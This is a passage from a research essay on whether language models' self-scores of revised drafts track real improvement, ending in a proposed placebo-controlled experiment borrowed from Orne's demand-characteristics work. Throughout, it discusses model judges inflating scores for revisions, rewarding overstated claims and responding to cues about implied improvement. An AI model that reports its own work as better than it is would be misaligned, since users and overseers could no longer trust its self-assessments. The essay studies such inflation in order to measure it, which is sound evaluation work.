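The models may still have had some ability to choose. Choosing can help only when a set contains both right and wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo can't have had many such sets in maths, where 93.6% of its answers were already right. Its choices raised accuracy in all three tests, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and stronger models generally did better. The models also chose much better when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with obviously wrong ones, such as a number 100 times too large. This suggests that they could follow the instructions but had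 trouble spotting their own more plausible mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues also repeated parts of the Self-Refine experiment and had the model that wrote the revisions judge them. It preferred the later version in 58.7% of comparisons for sentiment, 54.7% for required words, 53.3% for readable code, 52.4% for dialogue and 46.5% for acronyms. For dialogue and acronyms, it often scored the refined output lower than the previous version.

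Falling scores are hard to reconcile with either main explanation. If models simply reported improvement after every revision, the scores should have risen. They should also have risen if the revisions were better and the model could recognize this, and the blind human judges in the original experiment did prefer the refined replies and acronyms. The model may have missed improvements that people could see, or its revisions may have been worse than the original study's. If the scoring prompt contained no sign of a revision, the result is also compatible with a demand account in which the model raises its scores only when it sees such signs. The result does count against a general habit of scoring later drafts higher.

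Newer tests of whether models judge better than they write are more encouraging, at least in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own proofs step by step and compared their verdicts with human experts' verdicts. On all but a few problems, the models agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly.

A model that approved every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as its steps were correct, so a higher rate of agreement suggests that the models caught some of their own mistakes. The exception is a proof with mostly wrong steps, where a model that rejected every step would also agree with the experts most of the time.

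Facts may be harder for a model to check than proofs, because checking a fact often requires already knowing the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies of the generation-verification gap. One found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another documents cases where models are better at producing answers than checking them.

Training a model to judge its own solutions can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.

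### Ranking texts and tracking change

Even a scorer that ranks texts perfectly can be wrong about whether they have improved. Suppose a model correctly scores five essays at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The researcher then asks for revisions, and the model returns all five essays unchanged but scores each one a point higher the second time.

| Essay | True quality, both times | First score | Second score | Reported gain | Real gain |
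|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The scores rank the work perfectly both before and after, so the AUROC is 1 each time if a pass means a quality of 6 or more. Yet the score rose five times without any improvement in the work.

If a model adds an extra point to every score in the second round, the point cancels out when a researcher compares two essays from that round, so no measure of ranking within the round can detect it. The point doesn't cancel out when the researcher compares scores between rounds, and neither does the effect of a cue that appears only in the second prompt.

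A model can also rank essays wrongly but score their improvement accurately. Suppose it favors essays about libraries over essays about parking, so it gives a 9 to a library essay that deserves a 5 and a 6 to a parking essay that deserves a 7. If each essay then improves by a point and each score rises by a point, the scores reflect the improvement exactly, even though the ranking is wrong both times.

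Good calibration on separate questions also doesn't show that a model's rising self-scores reflect better work. A standard calibration test scores each answer once, in a prompt that doesn't mention an earlier draft, as in the first round. Such a test would show no error for the model in the table, because the extra point appears only when the model scores a revision.

A second problem is that a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence depends only on how hard the question is. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and gets it right once. It states 90% confidence in every answer to the easy question and 10% in every answer to the hard one. The ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.90, which is better than nearly every real result in this section. But because the confidence doesn't depend on the answer, it stays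 at 10% even when a revision turns a wrong answer to the hard question into a right one.

The main comparisons in Kadavath and colleagues' study mix answers to different questions, while the models in Jiang and colleagues' later study had to choose between answers to the same question. This difference probably explains part of why the earlier results were encouraging and the later ones discouraging.

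### Studies that measure change

A more direct test is to change a text in a known way and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with sentences that make scientific claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Some edits changed only a sentence's format, tone or word order. Others made the claim go further than the evidence, for instance by widening the population or deleting a word like "may". Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided which edits changed the claim. Seven models then graded the sentences.

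On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it after 31.9% of the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most real edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9.3%. The judges noticed 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most", and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. So if a revision of the library essay changes "Sunday opening may help working parents" to "will help", the scorer could easily miss the overstatement and reward the firmer tone.

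Most of these judges were small, fast models, and a judge has more changes to detect in a revised essay than in one altered word. But other work also finds that judges respond to the wrong changes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model that compared pairs of replies tended to miss improvements in content and favour changes in style. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) found that repeated revision substantially raised a model judge's scores for patent drafts. The judge's reliability, measured against a professional patent attorney, depended strongly on which aspect of quality it was rating.

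In the programming study, Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which lowered the estimates and made them better calibrated. Comparing the drops for working and failing code helps separate a real signal from a general shift in the numbers. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working code and 12 for failing code, so almost all of the improvement was a uniform shift. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for working code and 16 for failing code, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. For these two models, the instruction may have helped the reviewer find real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

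Kaddour and colleagues also had models estimate the chance of success at three points during a task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It fell more in tasks that Claude went on to complete (46 points) than in tasks that it failed (38 points), so the decline was, if anything, slightly misleading. A model's ratings can therefore change a lot during a task without tracking its progress, and they can fall as well as rise.

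A model's confidence can also rise as its answer gets worse. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes research in which a user persuades a model to abandon a correct answer, and the probability the model assigns to its own words sometimes rises as the answer becomes wrong.

Zhang also tested whether a program could predict, from the first answer alone, when a revision would help, which is hard because the model can't necessarily fix an answer that is likely to be wrong. On the reading questions, where revising every answer had made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate, using the program to choose which answers to revise raised accuracy to 86.0%, about 5 points above the first answers. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the program blocked the useful revisions and accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

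*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) is one of the few studies that follow both model scores and expert scores over many drafts. An AI system refined its advice on growing rice in Japan ten times, and crop scientists and language models rated every version on the same seven criteria.

| Raters | First version | Best version | Last version |
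|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

When the advice improved early on, the models' scores rose by 1.4 points, close to the scientists' 1.2. When it later got worse, the models' scores fell by only 1.0 point from the peak, while the scientists' fell by 2.3. By the last version, the scientists rated the advice a point lower than at the start, but the models rated it 0.4 points higher. The gap between the models' and scientists' scores had grown from 1.1 points to 2.5.

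## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Pan and colleagues varied what the judge knew about an essay's history, but they included an unchanged essay only by accident. Kapetanovic and colleagues kept their texts unchanged, but they never stated in their prompts that a text had improved. A small team could run one experiment that keeps the texts unchanged and varies what the judge is told about their history, and use human readers to check the results.

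### Four texts and four descriptions

The design comes from drug research. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes a study by Ross and colleagues that used stimulant, sedative and placebo capsules. People took each kind with a description of the stimulant's effects, with a description of the sedative's effects, or without knowing that they were taking a drug. Comparing the groups shows how much of the response comes from the drug and how much from what people expect.

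The essay version of the experiment works like a drug trial, with text in place of the drug. The team collects first drafts, half written by people and half by the model being tested. The model then writes three new versions of each draft: a revision meant to improve it, a rewording meant to keep its quality the same, and a deliberately worse version.

A fresh copy of the model scores every text under four conditions. In one, the prompt leaves out the text's history. In the other three, it describes the text as the result of a request to improve an essay, reword it or make it worse.

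| Text | No history | "Improve" | "Reword" | "Make worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blind | placebo revision | false history | false history |
| Revision | blind | true history | false history | false history |
| Rewording | blind | false history | true history | false history |
| Worse version | blind | false history | false history | true history |

The sixteen prompts should have the same layout, with an irrelevant line of similar length in place of the history in the blind prompt. Otherwise, the presence of a label could itself change the score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score four documents under six filenames. The documents scored higher on average when the filename included a person's name than when it was just "Document".

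The description should leave out the first draft and its score. A scorer given both texts could detect that the placebo revision was a copy, and an earlier score would anchor the new one. The experiment therefore tests only a short description, whereas the dialogue in the study by Pan and colleagues contained much more.

Each description also needs several wordings, because a result from one wording may not hold for others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both prompt wordings and test items as random samples from all those a researcher might have used.

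### Checking the texts

The worse version should differ from the original only in known ways. To make scientific claims overstate the evidence, Chen and colleagues allowed exactly one edit, which had to preserve the facts and tone and keep the length almost the same. Their judges missed most of these edits, so a single edit is probably too small for this experiment, and the team should make several per essay.

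Human raters should confirm that the rewording is no better or worse than the original. For a similar check, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare 500 pairs of original and edited answers for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality.

The revision may also fail to improve the essay, and then a flat blind score could come from an accurate scorer or from one that can't recognise improvement. To tell these apart, the team needs some revisions that are clearly better. The models tested by Lee and colleagues improved much more when they knew what was missing, so for some essays the team should tell the writer which faults to fix.

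### Measuring the real change

Human raters use the same rubric as the model and see no description. As in the study by Pan and colleagues, nobody rates two versions of the same essay. If the task has an answer key, the team can use it instead of human raters.

Checking individual faults can also show whether the scorer's criticisms disappeared because the writer fixed the problems. In *LLM-REVal*, the model reviewers didn't repeat 117 of their criticisms after the papers were revised. Two of the study's authors compared the relevant paragraphs and agreed that 81 of the problems had improved. For the other 36, at least one of them saw no improvement. Some of those criticisms may have disappeared by chance, since a reviewer doesn't list every fault each time.

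If the loop keeps only higher-scoring drafts, the team should also rescore every kept draft in a new conversation to measure how much luck contributed to the rise in scores.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to average scores if one cause produced the whole rise. "Own style" means self-preference when a human wrote the first draft of the essay, and "unseen faults" means new faults that the model can't detect.

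| Comparison | Real gains | Implied request | Lucky scores | Own style | Unseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision against original, both blind | higher | same | same | higher | higher |
| The same two texts, human raters | higher | same | same | same | same or lower |
| Original described as improved, against original blind | same | higher | same | same | same |
| Revision described as made worse, against revision described as improved | same | lower | same | same | same |
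| Rewording against original, both blind | same | same | same | higher | same |
| Worse version against original, both blind | lower | lower | lower | lower | same |
| Kept version scored afresh, against its recorded score | same | same | lower | same | same |

The "make worse" description tests whether the scorer responds to what a description means or just to any mention of an edit. The judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested failed a similar check with swapped labels.

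Testing the prediction about unseen faults requires worse versions with faults that the model may not detect. If the team thinks the model rewards invented evidence, some of the worse versions should contain it. A spelling mistake would be a poor test, because the model can probably detect it.

### Splitting a rise into parts

Suppose that the experiment gives these average self-scores for the original essays and their revisions. The numbers are invented.

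| Text | Blind | Described as improved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Revision | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The full rise is from 6.4 to 7.9, or 1.5 points. It has three parts:

- Text: 6.9 − 6.4 = 0.5. The blind scorer prefers the revision by this much.
- Context: 7.0 − 6.4 = 0.6. The description adds this much when the text hasn't changed.
- Interaction: 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The description adds 1.0 to the revision but only 0.6 to the original.

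If blind human raters see a gain of 0.3 on the same scale, they confirm 0.3 of the 0.5 points attributed to the text. The other 0.2 could come from the model's preference for its own style or from faults it doesn't detect. In the earlier formula, ΔS is then 1.5, ΔQ is 0.3 and inflation has grown by 1.2, so a fifth of the rise reflects better work.

The interaction depends on the text and the context together. A researcher who always gave the scorer the description would see the score rise from 7.0 to 7.9 and might attribute 0.9 points to the text. Another who studied only the revision would see the score rise from 6.9 to 7.9 when the description was added, and might attribute 1.0 point to the context. These add up to 1.9 points, more than the whole rise, because both figures include the interaction.

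Interactions like this occur in medicine. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, gave healthy volunteers either hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, or a placebo, and told them truthfully or falsely which one it was. On a measure of drowsiness over seven hours, the drug alone added 58.3 points and the belief alone added 40.8. Together they added 139.7, which leaves 40.6 for the interaction. Even with more than 300 people in these groups, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction ran from −2.3 to 83.5.

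An interaction in the essay scores could mean that a scorer told about an improvement reads more carefully and detects gains it would otherwise miss. It could also mean that the scorer gives a larger bonus to text that looks plausibly improved. In the invented example, the human raters saw a smaller gain than the blind scorer did, so there is no sign that the blind scorer missed any gains.

Hammami and colleagues also asked about itchiness, which neither the drug nor the description was supposed to affect. A scoring prompt could include a similar control, such as a rating of how well the essay keeps to its topic. If every version keeps to the topic equally well but this rating rises when the prompt mentions an improvement, the scorer is probably raising all its ratings.

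### Orne's quasi-controls

Orne also proposed three easier methods for finding out what an experiment's cues suggest. In each, he asked people to help work out what the procedure revealed. He called these people quasi-controls because they don't receive the same treatment as an ordinary control group.

- Inquiry: the researcher asks subjects afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which subjects don't want to admit that they saw through the study and the researcher doesn't want to have to replace them.
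- Non-experiment: the researcher explains the procedure to people who won't go through it and asks them to respond as if they had.
- Simulation: people pretend to have had the treatment, and an experimenter who doesn't know who is pretending tests them.

Orne applied the second method to studies of sensory deprivation, in which isolated volunteers reported hallucinations. These tended to start about two-thirds of the way through, whether the session lasted eight hours or three weeks. When Orne and his colleagues asked other people to guess how they would react to isolation, the guesses closely resembled the published results.

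This didn't prove that expectations had caused the hallucinations, so Orne and Karl Scheibe ran another experiment. They put people in a well-lit room with food, water and an optional task, but kept the trappings of a deprivation study, including a tray of emergency drugs and a "panic button". These cues alone produced many of the effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

The non-experiment is easy to adapt for a model. The prompt contains the first library essay, its score of 6, the comments and the request to improve it, but no revision. The model then predicts the second score. If it predicts an 8 and the real revision also gets an 8, these cues alone could have produced that score.

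They may not have done so. Orne compares this to a strong sleeping pill. People who only imagine taking one will probably act drowsy, and so will people who take one, but the pill still works. A model may likewise predict an 8 because revisions of this kind usually deserve an 8.

A wrong prediction is more informative than a correct one. If the model predicts an 8 but gives the real revision a 6, something in the text must have outweighed the cues. The team can also use predictions to choose prompt wordings before the main experiment. For instance, if the irrelevant line in the blind prompt changes the predicted score, it isn't neutral and needs replacing.

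### Scores near the top of the scale

An essay that starts at 9 has little room to rise. The scale's upper limit can also hide an interaction. If the scale in the invented example stopped at 7.5, the revision described as improved would score at most 7.5, and the measured interaction would be zero.

The team should therefore start with mediocre essays. Popov chose documents that were "not very good", and all 10,944 scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 used only three values for 76% of its scores. With such a scorer, a small average effect means the model gives the higher of two common scores slightly more often, and a single scoring can't reveal that shift.

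### Repeated calls are not independent essays

A researcher can score one essay a thousand times for a few dollars, but the result applies only to that essay. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model as separate participants makes results look more precise than they are.

Popov's first study shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored documents 0.28 points higher on average when the filename named a rival model. Each combination of document and filename had 152 scorings, so the standard error is 0.015 if the scorings are the sample. But the effects on the four documents were −0.11, +0.52, +0.77 and −0.07. If the documents are the sample, the standard error is about 0.22, and the average effect could easily be zero. In a second study, Popov used 90 texts from 30 writing tasks, with 12 scorings per condition, and treated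 the writing task as the unit of analysis.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends choosing the unit of analysis before collecting data. Lin also notes that some research software stores answers and returns the same one when a prompt repeats, so ten scorings may be one score returned ten times. Adding a unique code to each prompt prevents this.

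### How many essays?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for comparing two conditions on the same essays. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of essays is:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest average effect worth detecting, ω is the standard deviation of the true effect across essays, σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one text, and K is the number of scorings per condition. Suppose δ is 0.3 points, ω is 0.8 and σ is 0.7.

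| Scorings per condition | Essays needed | Total scorings for two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 284 |
| 10 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 57 | 11,400 |

Scoring each essay 100 times instead of 10 lowers the number of essays required by only eight, because extra scorings don't reduce the differences between essays. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many essays as detecting a simple effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

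Human ratings are the main constraint on the experiment. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and three people rate each version, detecting a gain of 0.3 takes about 190 essays. Scoring both the original and the revision of each essay requires 1,140 ratings, or 190 hours at ten minutes each.

Running the model is cheap by comparison. Scoring 190 essays ten times under all sixteen conditions takes 30,400 calls. Popov's second study used 25,920 calls and cost about $48, but the model's replies were only numbers, and longer replies would cost more.

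With sixteen conditions, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The team should publish a short list of planned comparisons in advance and correct for how many there are. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can make this correction, resample whole groups of related scores and calculate sample sizes.

### Models that recognise the test

A scorer may detect signs of a trick if an essay described as improved still has obvious faults. Orne and Frederick Evans had a similar problem when they tested what hypnotised people do if the hypnotist unexpectedly leaves. They staged a power failure, and the experimenter rushed out as if to fix it. Five of the six people who were only pretending to be hypnotised kept up the act for the full half hour. They had worked out that the failure was fake because the overhead lights had stayed on and a recording machine was still running.

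The researchers fixed these details and repeated the experiment. This time, five of the six pretenders stopped pretending as soon as they were alone. Because the pretenders now believed the power failure was real, the researchers could take the hypnotised group's behaviour more seriously.

The team can use a separate copy of the model in the same way, giving it the full scoring prompt and asking whether the text fits its description and whether the prompt looks like part of an experiment. If the copy often spots the placebo revisions, the prompts need more work. The team shouldn't ask the scorer itself until it has given its score, because the question is also a cue. The answers are not conclusive, since a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the score.

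The experiment should also send prompts to the model the same way the real loop does. Popov tested one document with and without Claude's name in the filename, using three set-ups. The name raised Claude's average score by 0.69 points through an outside service, had almost no effect when the text was pasted into Anthropic's own software, and lowered the score by 0.28 points when Claude opened the document as an uploaded file.

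### The minimum check

The best single check is to have the model score the first and last drafts again, blind. Each scoring takes place in a new conversation with the same rubric and no history, and the user compares the averages. In the invented example, this would reduce the rise from 1.5 points to 0.5. It removes the effect of the description and any luck in the scores the loop recorded.

Repeated scoring is worthwhile for a single essay, because the user wants to know only about that essay. With the noise assumed above, scoring each draft ten times measures the difference to within about 0.6 points, and scoring each forty times measures it to within about 0.3.

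The check can't show whether the remaining 0.5 is a real improvement, because the blind copy has the same biases and blind spots as the writer. Only an answer key or a blind human reader can settle that. The check also can't show why the other 1 point of the gain disappeared. The user would have to add a placebo revision to find out whether the description alone would have raised the score.
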